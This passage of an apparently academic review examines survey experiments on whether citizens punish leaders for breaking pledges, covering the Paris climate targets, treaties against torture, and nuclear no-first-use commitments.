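In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25 percent. They randomly varied what the government did next and asked whether respondents approved. Approval was 73 percent when the government met the pledge, 64 percent when it cut emissions by 5 percent, and 17 percent when it passed no new laws. Making one-fifth of the promised cut thus lowered approval by only 9 points, while doing nothing lowered it by 56.

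Falling short of the pledge lowered approval by similarly small amounts across parties (8 points among Democrats, 11 among independents and 7 among Republicans). Republicans were more tolerant of doing nothing, but only about a quarter of them approved of it, compared with 59 percent who approved of meeting the pledge.

Every respondent read about a pledge, so these figures combine anger at a broken promise with ordinary support for cutting emissions. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, separated the two by telling some respondents that the United States had refused to join and had promised nothing. They asked which policy the government should choose, not whether respondents approved of a leader. Among respondents told there was no pledge, 64 percent preferred a 25 percent cut costing households $32 a month to no action, compared with 78 percent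 of those told there was one. The pledge added 14 points to an existing majority, which suggests that most of the hostility to inaction in the approval experiment was about the policy rather than the broken promise.

When the alternative was a 10 percent cut costing $10 a month, the pledge had a larger effect, raising support for the more ambitious cut from 36 to 65 percent. Unlike Chaudoin's protectionists, the people least inclined towards the promised policy also responded strongly. Republican support for a 25 percent cut over no action rose from 46 to 66 percent, a bigger increase than among Democrats or independents.

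This result may differ from the one on trade because fewer Republicans supported the cut to begin with, so more of them could change their minds. Another possible reason is that the text stated beside each option whether it would honour or violate the pledge, which is a more forceful reminder than one argument from unnamed analysts. Still, the result suggests that a promise can change what people want the government to do, as well as what they think of a leader who breaks it.

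A pledge had less effect when the promised policy was more expensive. Tingley and Tomz varied the monthly cost of the larger cut while keeping the smaller one at $10. At $64, a pledge raised support for the larger cut by 36 points, from 27 to 63 percent. At $128, it raised support by 26 points, from 19 to 45 percent, so most people still preferred to break the promise.

The pledge also had no effect when both options would break it. About three-quarters of respondents preferred a 10 percent cut to no action, whether or not the government had promised 25 percent. When the government promised 30 percent, more than any option would achieve, 57 percent supported the 25 percent cut over the smaller one, compared with 65 percent when it promised 25 percent.

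Foreign criticism lowered approval of partly keeping the promise. When respondents read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed, approval of the 5 percent cut fell from 64 to 42 percent. Approval of doing nothing hardly changed, probably because people already thought poorly of it. If other countries criticised only governments that broke their pledges, a government that fully kept its promise would have an approval rating about 30 points higher than one that made the partial cut, instead of 9 points higher. An apology and a promise to do more reduced the loss of approval from criticism to 8 points.

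Neither set of experiments varied whether other countries kept their own promises. People generally support climate action more when other countries also act, but Tingley and Tomz point out that a pledge could strengthen or weaken this tendency. Citizens might feel released from a promise that others have broken, or might think their country should keep its word regardless. Tingley and Tomz also cite work suggesting that one country's backsliding under the Paris Agreement might not reduce support for action elsewhere.

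Even if that is right, it may not apply to promises of military restraint, because a country that keeps a promise not to arm while its rival arms may well become easier to attack. Continuing to cut emissions while others do not makes a country pay more than its share, but does not create that risk. Experiments on conduct in war test reciprocity more directly.

### When a hawkish majority dislikes the pledge

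As a rough calculation, suppose that 60 percent of the public wants the action a leader has promised not to take, 20 percent opposes it and 20 percent has no view. If these groups penalize the leader for breaking the pledge as much as Chaudoin's protectionists, free traders and people with no view, respectively, penalized leaders for breaking trade agreements, the average penalty is about 8 points.

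Suppose also that supporters of the action approve of a leader who acts *p* points more than one who holds back, that opponents favor restraint by the same margin, and that nobody gives extra credit for a kept promise. The public then prefers action by 0.6*p* − 0.2*p*, or 0.4*p*. Keeping the pledge is more popular only if *p* is below about 19. Chaudoin's protectionists and free traders differed by 38 points in their approval of the same import restrictions. If *p* were that large, the public would prefer action by about 15 points, and the leader would gain roughly 7 or 8 points by breaking the pledge.

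The pledge would still have halved the reward for acting, which could matter to a leader who already preferred restraint. But a rival would be unwise to count on it to restrain a leader who wanted to act or who followed public opinion. The South Korean result supports this reading, since majority support for joining the Quad cancelled out a clear penalty for breaking a promise not to join.

If Chaudoin is right that people without a settled view care most about consistency, a pledge is also likely to weaken when it is most needed. Many voters may have no opinion when a government promises not to develop an unfamiliar weapon. An alarming move by a rival would give some of them an opinion, probably in favour of responding, and they would then object less if the government broke its promise.

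The Paris experiments give some reason to expect better, because the pledge led many people to support a policy they would otherwise have rejected. But it did not produce a majority when keeping the promise was very expensive, and hawks who believe that restraint leaves their country exposed are likely to see it as a similarly heavy burden. If voters take their views on restraint from their party, as Guisinger argues they do on trade, leaders may be able to persuade supporters that restraint is safe when they want to keep the pledge, or that it has become dangerous when they want to break it.

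## Torture and other breaches of the laws of war

Governments that join the Geneva Conventions and the Convention against Torture make a legal promise not to abuse prisoners, even in wars where abuse might seem useful. Keeping that promise can look dangerous, while keeping a trade agreement or a climate target usually does not, so evidence on torture is a closer guide to promises of military restraint than evidence on trade or climate. Political scientists have often tested whether the law changes what citizens think of torture, but most of their experiments measure support for the policy instead of approval of a leader who broke a promise.

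### What a legal prompt measures

In a typical experiment, all participants read about a forbidden policy, such as torturing captured fighters for information, and then say whether they support it. One group also reads a legal prompt, a sentence stating that the policy would violate a treaty or law.

The effect of reading about the law on respondents' answers is closer to a change in policy preference, like the one the Paris pledge produced, than to a penalty for breaking a promise. If reading about the law makes fewer people want the forbidden action, a leader loses less support by showing restraint, even if nobody would have minded the breach itself.

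People may also judge a leader differently from the leader's policy. A citizen might oppose torture but stand by a president who used it after a terrorist attack, or favour torture but think less of a president who signed a treaty and then ignored it. Most of these experiments also do not include a president who refuses to torture, so they cannot show whether voters would prefer a leader who kept the promise to one who broke it.

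The United States had joined these treaties long before the surveys, so the promise existed for both groups, and the prompt changed only what respondents had just read. Suppose that 60 percent of them already knew that torture was illegal, and that the prompt influenced only the other 40 percent. A 6-point fall in average support would then mean a 15-point fall among that 40 percent, and the treaties might already have lowered support among the rest. The experiment would then understate the effect of the law. But it could also overstate it, because the law is fresher in the mind of someone who read about it a few seconds ago than in the mind of a voter who heard about it on the news last month.

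### The treaties against torture

Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, surveyed 2,817 American adults in 2008. The survey described torture as a way to get information from captured combatants. Some respondents also read that torture violates principles of international law to which the United States had committed itself in several treaties. Reading this lowered support for torture by 6 percentage points.

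The political importance of a 6-point fall in support for torture depends on where support starts. A fall from 53 percent turns a majority into a minority, but after a fall from 70 percent, a president who refuses to torture still defies most voters.

Wallace also varied whether the captives belonged to regular armed forces and whether the enemy tortured Americans. The prompt had its largest effect in the versions where the pressure to torture was greatest. Reactions also differed strongly by political ideology. This matters to a president who depends mainly on one side's voters, because an average fall of 6 points can hide a group whose views the law hardly changes.

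A second national survey tested whether support for torture depended on how binding a treaty was, how precisely it defined what it prohibited, and how far governments had handed its enforcement to third parties. Whether the treaty was binding made little difference. Precise rules and outside enforcement mattered much more, although liberals and conservatives responded to these features differently.

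This is mildly encouraging for political pledges, which usually have no legal force. The result on precision fits Levy and colleagues' suspicion that voters are more lenient when a leader breaks a vague promise. A vague ban on torture also makes it easier for a government to deny that it has broken its word. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain was torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or a similarly serious injury. That argument would have been much harder to make if the rule had named the banned techniques.

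The result on enforcement is less encouraging, since a government that announces its own restraint seldom gives an outside body the power to judge it. Every version in Wallace's second survey also described an international agreement, so the survey cannot show whether a leader's promise would have influenced anyone without one.

### A conflicting result

In *International Law, Constitutional Law, and Public Support for Torture* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg surveyed 2,159 American adults and found that the law had no clear effect on support for torture. They compared international law with the American constitution, which might carry more weight with voters who distrust foreign institutions.

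| What respondents read about the law | Support for torture |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Torture violates international law | 49.2% |
| Torture violates the constitution | 46.5% |
| Torture violates both | 50.2% |

None of these figures differs significantly from the others. The international law prompt lowered support by about 2 points. If the four groups were of similar size, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 4, which includes Wallace's 6-point effect. An experiment with groups of about 540 people would miss a true 6-point effect about half the time.

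Comparing halves of the sample in the same table gives a more precise estimate. Average support was 49.7 percent among the half who read that torture violated international law, either alone or together with the constitution, and 48.8 percent among the other half. That is a rise of about 1 point, with an interval from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 5. A true effect of 6 points would rarely produce that result. The comparison assumes that reading about international law has the same effect on people who also read about the constitution, but it may add little for them.

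Wallace also varied the enemy's conduct and the type of captive, and the law mattered most in the harshest versions, while Chilton and Versteeg varied the source of the law. The surveys were also several years apart. By the later one, long public argument over American interrogation methods might have taught most people that torture was illegal, so a prompt telling them this would have added little.

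A larger replication makes both explanations less likely. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) repeated a simplified version of Wallace's experiment in seven democracies in January and February 2023, with about 3,000 people in each. Their version described all the captives as irregular fighters and left out whether the enemy used torture. In the American sample, the prompt still lowered support by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, almost the same as the 0.20 points in Wallace's original data. If the prompt had stopped working by 2016 because knowledge had spread so widely, it should not have worked in 2023 either. The remaining explanations for the conflicting result are the wording of the scenario, the sample and chance.

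Even if voters care little about the constitution, it may prevent torture because judges can enforce it. OpenGlobalRights' *Is public opinion an effective constraint on torture?* argues that American support for abusing detainees depends on how a question frames the issue, and that strong constitutional courts protect prisoners better than public opinion does. A pledge of restraint that no court can enforce does not give prisoners this judicial protection.

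### Seven countries

The 2023 replication also shows how much the law's effect varies between publics. The table gives average support for torture on a scale from 1 to 5, with both groups combined, and the change in support caused by the legal prompt. The figures come from the supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*.

| Country | Average support | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
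| India | 3.61 | −0.09 |
| Nigeria | 3.30 | −0.44 |
| Israel | 3.18 | −0.14 |
| United States | 2.73 | −0.23 |
| Brazil | 2.08 | −0.25 |
| Germany | 2.03 | −0.08 |
| Japan | 2.02 | −0.11 |

The prompt lowered support for torture in every country, by 0.19 points on average. The German and Indian results are borderline statistically significant. Brazilians were about as hostile to torture as Germans, but the prompt lowered their support three times as much, so low initial support does not explain the weak effect in Germany.

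These effects are small compared with the differences between countries. Average support for torture was about 1.6 points higher in India than in Germany, roughly eight times the average effect of the prompt. In India, Nigeria and Israel, average support was above the middle of the scale even among people who had read that torture was illegal. A leader in one of those countries who refused to torture on legal grounds would probably have disappointed many voters.

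The same respondents took part in an experiment on empty threats. Among Americans, an empty threat lowered approval of the leader by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. The legal prompt lowered support for torture by about a sixth of a standard deviation. This suggests that a reminder of the law influences opinion less than a leader's visible retreat does, but the comparison is rough because one question was about a leader and the other about a policy.

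Bassan-Nygate and colleagues also asked respondents how strongly they felt that countries should obey international law. The prompt had a larger effect on people who felt this strongly, and it did not raise support for torture among those who felt it weakly. In Chaudoin's study of trade, by contrast, news of a broken agreement seemed to matter most to people without a settled view. A prompt about torture may work mainly by reminding people of a principle they already hold.

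The surveys included only people who passed attention checks, so they probably exaggerate how much the law would matter to readers of an ordinary news story. Voters who skim an article about interrogation may miss the sentence on the treaties.

### When accusations backfire

Telling people that their country is breaking the law could raise support for the forbidden policy if they resent hearing it. For *Violence, Nonviolence, and the Effects of International Human Rights Law*, Lupu and Wallace (2019) ran experiments in India, Israel and Argentina on how citizens judge a government that represses its opponents. Learning that their government had violated international law lowered Indians' approval of it but probably raised approval in Israel, a sign of such a backlash.

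This seems to conflict with the 2023 replication, in which a legal prompt made Israelis less supportive of torture, but the two studies measured different things. The 2019 article concerned the repression of opposition groups at home and measured approval of a government that had already broken the law, while the replication concerned captured combatants and measured support for a policy. The same person could decide that torture is wrong and still rally to a government accused of breaking the law.

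If that is what happened, experiments on policy support don't measure the reaction that matters most to a leader. Lupu and Wallace measured something closer to the penalty for breaking a promise, since their respondents judged a government for its conduct, with or without news that it had broken the law. That news lowered respondents' opinion of the government in India but probably raised it in Israel.

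The Israeli finding is a single, uncertain result, and the replication neither confirms nor refutes it. Israelis also answered the later survey months before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and either event may have changed how they respond to accusations about the conduct of war.

In *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) ran large survey experiments in India, South Africa and two other countries that might help to punish an offender abroad. Accusations of law-breaking persuaded some people and provoked a backlash in others, depending on what they already believed and how much they trusted the accuser.

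Distrust of an accuser might understandably weaken an accusation, but it is less obvious why it would make anyone more favourable to the accused. One possibility is that people learn about the accuser as well as the accused. Someone who believes that a court is hostile to their country and condemns its army mainly when the army is winning may take a new condemnation as a sign that the army's methods work.

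An average can hide such divisions. If 70 percent of the public trusts the accuser and lowers its approval of the leader by 10 points, while the other 30 percent distrusts the accuser and raises its approval by 10, average approval falls by 4 points. Survey researchers would conclude that the law restrains the government. But if the leader's own supporters are mostly in the distrustful group, breaking the law makes the leader more popular with the people who decide whether the leader stays in office.

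Survey prompts about the law usually omit who is accusing the government. In the survey, respondents read as fact that torture is illegal, with the claim attributed to no foreign court or rival government. In real disputes over restraint pledges, the rival is often the first to allege a breach, and few citizens will trust it. But people do not always resent foreign criticism. In the Paris experiments, it lowered Americans' approval of a government that had only partly met its climate pledge.

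In Lupu and Wallace's experiments, violence by opposition groups raised support for government repression, and its effect was more consistent than that of the law. If publics reacted similarly to an enemy's conduct in war, leaders would find it harder to keep any promise to treat enemy soldiers well.

### When the enemy breaks the law first

Under the laws of war, a government generally must still treat prisoners humanely when the enemy abuses its own captives. The Third Geneva Convention bans reprisals against prisoners of war, and the Convention against Torture rules out war as a justification for torture. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a government suspend most other agreements after a serious breach by the other side, but not the rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people. The question here is whether citizens also see their country's promise as unconditional.

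Jonathan Chu's *A Clash of Norms?* (2019) found that Americans' preferences about the treatment of prisoners of war depended heavily on how the enemy treated its prisoners. This was most true of people who believed that the United States had a legal commitment to treat prisoners humanely. The results supported the view that people understand the law as a bargain, so learning about it makes them more willing to retaliate against an enemy that breaks it. The alternative was that learning about the law makes people averse to abusing prisoners whatever the enemy does.

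An invented example shows what this pattern implies. The table gives the share of people who support abusing prisoners.

| | Told of no legal commitment | Told of a legal commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy treats prisoners well | 30% | 20% |
| Enemy abuses prisoners | 45% | 42% |

The enemy's abuse raises support for retaliation by 15 points among people who know of no legal commitment and by 22 points among those who know of one. Knowing about the law therefore reduces support for abuse less when the enemy breaks it, by 3 points compared with 10 against a law-abiding enemy. Whenever knowing about the law makes people respond more to the enemy's conduct, the enemy's breach weakens the law's effect by the same amount, here 7 points.

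In Wallace's experiment, by contrast, the law mattered most when the pressure to torture was greatest. Chu argues that earlier studies missed the importance of reciprocity because they did not compare an enemy that clearly obeys the law with one that clearly breaks it.

Wallace's finding is also less certain than the average effect of the prompt. If the 2,817 respondents were split evenly among the four combinations of legal prompt and enemy conduct, the difference in the prompt's effect between the two kinds of enemy conduct would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is larger than the 6-point average effect. Chu's pattern has a different weakness if some people's belief in a legal commitment came from outside the experiment, because those people may also care more about fairness between enemies.

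*International Law, Military Effectiveness, and Public Support for Drone Strikes* (Kreps and Wallace, 2016) reports an experiment in which legal criticism lowered American support for drone strikes, while arguments about whether the strikes worked had less effect. The United States has mostly used such strikes against armed groups that do not follow the laws of war, so the law evidently kept some influence even when the enemy did not obey it. But the experiment was not designed to compare an enemy that obeyed the law with one that did not.

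*The Laws of War and Public Opinion* (Chilton 2015) used an experiment to study public pressure to obey the laws of war. Chilton says the results give qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to comply too. *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, also by Chilton, describes a scenario in which rebels attack the capital of an American ally and the president orders airstrikes. The rebels then shelter in civilians' homes, where American forces cannot hit them without endangering civilians. Respondents read different versions of the president's decision and say whether they approve.

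This design is more useful for judging restraint pledges than a question about whether torture is acceptable. It measures how people react to a decision, and it can compare a president who keeps bombing with one who stops. It also makes the downside of restraint clear, since the rebels gain protection by hiding among civilians.

Together, the experiments suggest that a reminder of the law still reduces support for breaking it when the enemy has broken it, but probably by less than the enemy's breach raises that support. In the invented example, support for abuse is 42 percent among people who know that it is illegal and that the enemy is committing it, and 30 percent among people who know nothing of the law but think the enemy treats prisoners well. A leader might still keep the promise, but would face growing public pressure to break it.

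Voters may abandon promises not to build or deploy a weapon more readily than promises not to torture. Many people think torture is wrong whatever the enemy does, and treaties prohibit it on the same terms. A pledge not to arm often rests on the expectation that the rival will not arm either, so voters have an additional reason to abandon it if the rival arms. However, people do not judge military policy only by its usefulness. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger 2026) tested whether Americans' support for a military intervention depends on the consent of the local population, using an experiment that varied several features of the intervention at once. The findings challenge the common view that Americans support wars only when the likely benefits exceed the costs.

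### Do the surveys encourage war crimes?

In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) object that experiments of this kind may change the attitudes they are supposed to measure. They found that asking Americans their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. Telling people about earlier survey results could also increase support for war crimes.

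A plausible reason is that respondents learn from the question. Asking whether the government should torture prisoners seems to imply that torture is an option. Someone unsure of the law may conclude that it is legal, or at least that reasonable people disagree. Reading that many other Americans support torture would strengthen that impression.

Questions about law and ethics seem to reduce support for war crimes. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that support for a strike on civilians dropped among people who had first answered such questions, and suggests that merely hearing someone raise ethical concerns might turn people against war crimes. Carpenter told UMass Amherst that Americans become more willing to accept war crimes when political debate leaves out the Geneva Conventions. Carpenter and Montgomery also found more respect for the laws of war when they used more neutral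 wording than an influential earlier survey on killing civilians and using nuclear weapons.

The scenario can also bias answers. The Duck of Minerva post *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) criticised an experiment by Michael Horowitz on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Horowitz tested whether people became more supportive if the weapons were more effective or protected their country's soldiers. The post objected that the experiment never described the weapons killing civilians or malfunctioning, though an earlier survey had shown that people worried about such possibilities. Wallace's description of torture as a way to obtain information may similarly lead respondents to assume that torture produces reliable information.

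Random assignment partly addresses this objection. If the question makes everyone more tolerant of torture by the same amount, the difference between people who saw the legal prompt and those who did not stays the same. On that assumption, the objection undermines claims such as "half of Americans support torture", but not the 6-point effect of the law.

The assumption may be wrong, however. Suppose 40 percent of Americans support torture before anyone asks them about it. The survey question makes torture seem legal and raises support to 46 percent. The legal prompt corrects that mistake, and support among those who read it returns to 40 percent. The experiment would correctly report a 6-point difference, but the prompt would only have reversed the question's effect. The same reminder might have no effect outside the survey, where the question had not misled anyone.

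Researchers could check whether the question itself distorts the answers by asking some respondents about the law but not whether they support breaking it, and asking others whether they support breaking it before presenting any scenario. They could also state the arguments for and against the policy in equal detail. The replication in seven countries shows that the effect of the prompt recurs in different publics, but it does not rule out such a distortion, because every respondent answered the same kind of question.

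Political debate can resemble the surveys more than the objection implies. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Donald Trump promised to bring back waterboarding (simulated drowning), inviting voters to treat torture as a policy choice. If such invitations weaken people's grasp of the law, a survey that does the same may give a realistic picture of opinion during a campaign, but a poor one of opinion in quieter times. A leader who wants to abandon a pledge of restraint could then make the breach more popular by asking the public to consider it and by citing polls in which many people already approve.

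## Nuclear weapons and promises not to use them first

No nuclear-armed state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though none has joined a treaty that bans the weapons outright. Many governments, by contrast, have tortured prisoners despite signing treaties against it. A no-first-use pledge is a promise never to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has used them first. If public revulsion explains the restraint since 1945, a leader could easily keep such a pledge, because voters would want the leader to hold back anyway. But if states have held back because nuclear strikes offered too little advantage, voters may want the leader to break the pledge in the first crisis where a strike looks useful.

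### The claim of a nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo protects the world from nuclear war. She says people find the use of nuclear weapons so abhorrent that they do not weigh it against other options. A taboo is stronger than an ordinary norm, which people may set aside when the benefits are large enough. Joshua Schwartz disputes Tannenwald's claim in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024). He explains that a taboo could restrain a government through its leaders' consciences, voters at home or opinion abroad.

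The historical evidence includes the Vietnam War, in which the United States did not use nuclear weapons even though its enemy had none to retaliate with. American officials also worried about foreign reactions. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, argued that the United States would lose its allies if it used nuclear weapons to answer a new Soviet blockade of Berlin. But a leader might hold back because the available targets don't suit nuclear weapons, or because other states might follow the example. These motives are hard to separate from revulsion in the historical record, since a leader who rejects a strike for practical reasons may still call the decision a moral one.

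Survey experiments can test for a nuclear taboo by varying how useful a strike would be. If a taboo exists, support should stay very low however large the military advantage. Under Schwartz's easier test, a norm counts as strong if fewer than half of respondents approve of the strike.

These experiments mostly measure policy preferences, because the president in them has usually made no promise about nuclear weapons. They show how strong a preference the penalty for breaking a no-first-use pledge would have to outweigh, but not how large that penalty would be.

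### How support grows with military advantage

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, expected Americans to be strongly averse to using nuclear weapons and wanted to know how large an advantage would overcome that aversion. Respondents read an invented news story about a terrorist group in Syria that had obtained nuclear weapons, then chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on its base. The nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success in every version, while the conventional strike's chance varied. The researchers also asked whether respondents approved of a nuclear strike that had already taken place. Pacific Standard reports the results in *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*.

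| Chance that a conventional strike would succeed | Preferred a nuclear strike | Approved of a nuclear strike after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 20% | almost 48% |
| 70% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| 45% | 68.6% | 77.2% |

Press told the magazine that "you barely have to put a finger on the scale" to win people over. That seems too strong, because a fall in the chance of success from 90 to 70 percent triples the risk of failure, and the terrorists in the story had nuclear weapons. Each group also had only about 150 people. The confidence interval around 51.4 percent therefore runs from roughly 43 to 59, so it is unclear whether a majority preferred the strike. Still, chance cannot explain a rise from about 20 to 69 percent, and a taboo should have prevented that rise.

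When nuclear and conventional weapons were equally effective, many more people approved of a completed nuclear strike than preferred one to a conventional strike. Over a quarter of the public seems willing to approve of a nuclear strike that it would not have chosen. Leaders considering breaking a pledge may therefore have more freedom than polls about policy suggest. The same deference might help a leader who holds back, but the experiment did not measure approval of a president who chose the conventional strike.

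Support for a nuclear strike was lower when respondents were told it would kill many more civilians. In another version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional attack but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians instead of 100. In that version, 39 percent preferred the nuclear strike, and 52 percent approved of it after the event. When the military advantage was similar but no such death toll was mentioned, 69 percent preferred it and 77 percent approved.

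People who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Much like a no-first-use pledge, this reason is conditional. It gives voters grounds to oppose using nuclear weapons first, but loses most of its force once an enemy has already used them.

### Killing civilians to save soldiers

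In 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino presented Americans with a scenario modelled on President Truman's choice at the end of the Second World War. In it, the United States is at war with Iran, and a ground assault on Tehran would probably kill 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative is to attack an Iranian city from the air. According to *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, 60 percent of Americans approved of a nuclear attack, whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million.

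Approval of the attack did not change when the number of Iranian civilians killed for each American soldier saved rose from 5 to 100. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the study's most shocking finding was that 60 percent of respondents approved of killing 2 million civilians, and that American support for sparing civilians is "shallow". According to the CISAC summary, a higher death toll seemed to prompt people to justify the attack by calling it retribution or blaming the civilians.

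War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that respondents also had to choose between the ground assault and an air attack. They preferred the air attack, whether nuclear or conventional, when it would kill 100,000 people, but not when it would kill 2 million. The higher death toll changed which policy they wanted but not whether they would support a president who had ordered the attack, so the 60 percent figure does not mean that most Americans wanted to kill 2 million people.

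The choice also left out ending the war without victory. Schwartz repeated the experiment in 2021 with that option added, using a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. Of the respondents who read about an American strike, 53.7 percent approved of it. But only 40.1 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war, and about a third preferred it to withdrawing all American soldiers before Iran surrendered. About 43 percent considered the strike ethical.

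Support for nuclear use thus depends partly on which alternatives a government presents. A leader who wants to keep a pledge can talk about withdrawal or negotiation, while one who wants to break it can describe the choice as a nuclear strike or thousands of dead soldiers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments, begun in 2019, that varied the Iran scenario. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that their answers depend on the circumstances, how they think about the decision and their personalities.

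Americans are not unusually willing to support a nuclear strike. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use or attacks on civilians, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were the least willing. In each country, a majority or near majority would support using nuclear weapons if they were more effective than conventional ones, but support fell as more civilians died. The British results suggest that some publics would hold their leaders to a pledge more firmly than others, though military advantage mattered in Britain too.

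### Evidence of a stronger aversion

Experiments have found more opposition to using nuclear weapons against enemies that, unlike terrorists and Iran, could retaliate with their own. Schwartz cites work by Lauren Sukin in which most Americans and South Koreans opposed being the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict with Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened nuclear use. Schwartz also cites an experiment in which Russians disapproved more of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one during a war with NATO in the Baltic states. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian opinion on nuclear use against NATO countries stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine, despite the Russian government's nuclear threats.

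Schwartz considers these easier tests of the norm, because fear of retaliation gives people a selfish reason to object. That matters for the debate about a taboo but less for judging a pledge between two nuclear powers. Their fear of retaliation is real and makes the promise easier to keep, whether or not anyone finds the weapons abhorrent.

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, tried to separate dislike of the weapon from dislike of its effects. In January 2023, they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. Each respondent judged ten pairs of possible American strikes on a munitions factory. The weapon, the target country, the chance of success and the number of deaths varied randomly and independently. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature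 while the others stay the same on average.

The table shows how each change affected approval on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
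| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Using a nuclear instead of a conventional weapon lowered approval about five times as much as a 30-point gain in the chance of success raised it. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike likely to succeed and a non-nuclear strike with a 65 percent chance of success, 76 percent chose the non-nuclear strike. Press and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

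Allison and colleagues name casualties as the strongest influence on support, and respondents said the same about their own choices. Yet switching to nuclear weapons lowered approval more than raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". Part of the weapon's effect may still be due to casualties. The descriptions gave no numbers, so respondents could have imagined many more deaths from a nuclear strike than from a conventional one with the same description. Raising the death toll to "a massive amount" lowered approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 points but of a nuclear strike by only 0.30, which suggests that people had already assumed a nuclear strike would kill a great many.

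Fear of retaliation is another possible explanation. Allison and colleagues argue that it was secondary, because respondents thought a significant counterattack was about equally likely after conventional and chemical strikes (87.1 and 87.6 percent), and more likely after biological strikes than after nuclear ones. But the researchers did not ask how damaging the counterattack would be. Respondents might have expected China to retaliate after any of these strikes, but feared nuclear retaliation only after a nuclear strike.

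The stakes also differed from those in the earlier experiment. A factory that makes weapons for someone else's war is less alarming than terrorists with nuclear bombs, and Allison and colleagues acknowledge that people might put more weight on success after an attack on American territory. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Americans seem averse enough to nuclear weapons to forgo a moderate military gain when the stakes are limited, but not when a conventional failure looks disastrous.

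Americans objected slightly more to nuclear strikes than to chemical or biological ones, even though the United States has joined treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons and has made no such commitment about nuclear weapons. If aversion came mainly from the government's promises, the order should have been reversed. An earlier experiment found chemical weapons less acceptable than nuclear ones, so the order is uncertain, but a strong aversion to nuclear weapons evidently doesn't require a promise.

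### What allies would think

A leader who breaks a no-first-use pledge could also face disapproval abroad, as Dulles feared over Berlin. Schwartz tested this by varying which country carried out a hypothetical nuclear strike. About 800 Americans read that the United States, France, Russia or Pakistan had used a nuclear weapon to destroy an Islamic State atomic weapons laboratory, accidentally killing 1,000 civilians. Approval was 53.8 percent when the United States carried out the strike and 54.3 percent when France did, but only about 40 percent for Russia and 44 percent for Pakistan.

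Schwartz predicted that Americans would judge an ally more harshly than their own government, but found no evidence that they did. Indians likewise approved of an American strike about as much as an Indian one, and approved less of a Pakistani one. In another experiment, Americans also judged Russia more harshly than the United States for using conventional weapons. Their lower approval of Russia therefore seems to reflect distrust of the country more than a special objection to its use of nuclear weapons.

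Allied publics may therefore be a weaker check than American leaders have assumed. But none of the foreign governments that respondents judged had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the target also threatened respondents' own countries. An ally that had relied on a no-first-use pledge for its own safety, perhaps because it was close to the fighting, might react very differently if its partner broke the pledge.

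### Explicit and ambiguous threats

The wording of a commitment may matter as much as its content. The United States has long practised "calculated ambiguity", hinting that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a chemical or biological attack but not saying that it would. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical weapons. Sagan argued in 2000 that such hints create a commitment trap, in which a president may feel forced to use nuclear weapons if the enemy attacks anyway, to avoid looking unreliable at home and abroad.

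An experiment with 1,001 American adults tested whether voters would create this trap. Respondents read an invented social media post in which President Smith announced that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. One group read only this warning. A second group also read an ambiguous threat from the president that the response would be "overwhelming and devastating" and that all military options were on the table. A third group read the warning with an explicit threat to strike back with nuclear weapons.

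Two days later in the scenario, North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The president responded with either a nuclear or a non-nuclear strike. Respondents rated the president's handling of the crisis on a seven-point scale and said whether they themselves preferred to use nuclear weapons.

The first comparison involved only presidents who used non-nuclear force. Approval was no lower for the president who had made an ambiguous threat than for the one who had made no threat, but it was significantly lower for the one who had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. All three responded to the attack in the same way, so the difference must come from what they had said beforehand.

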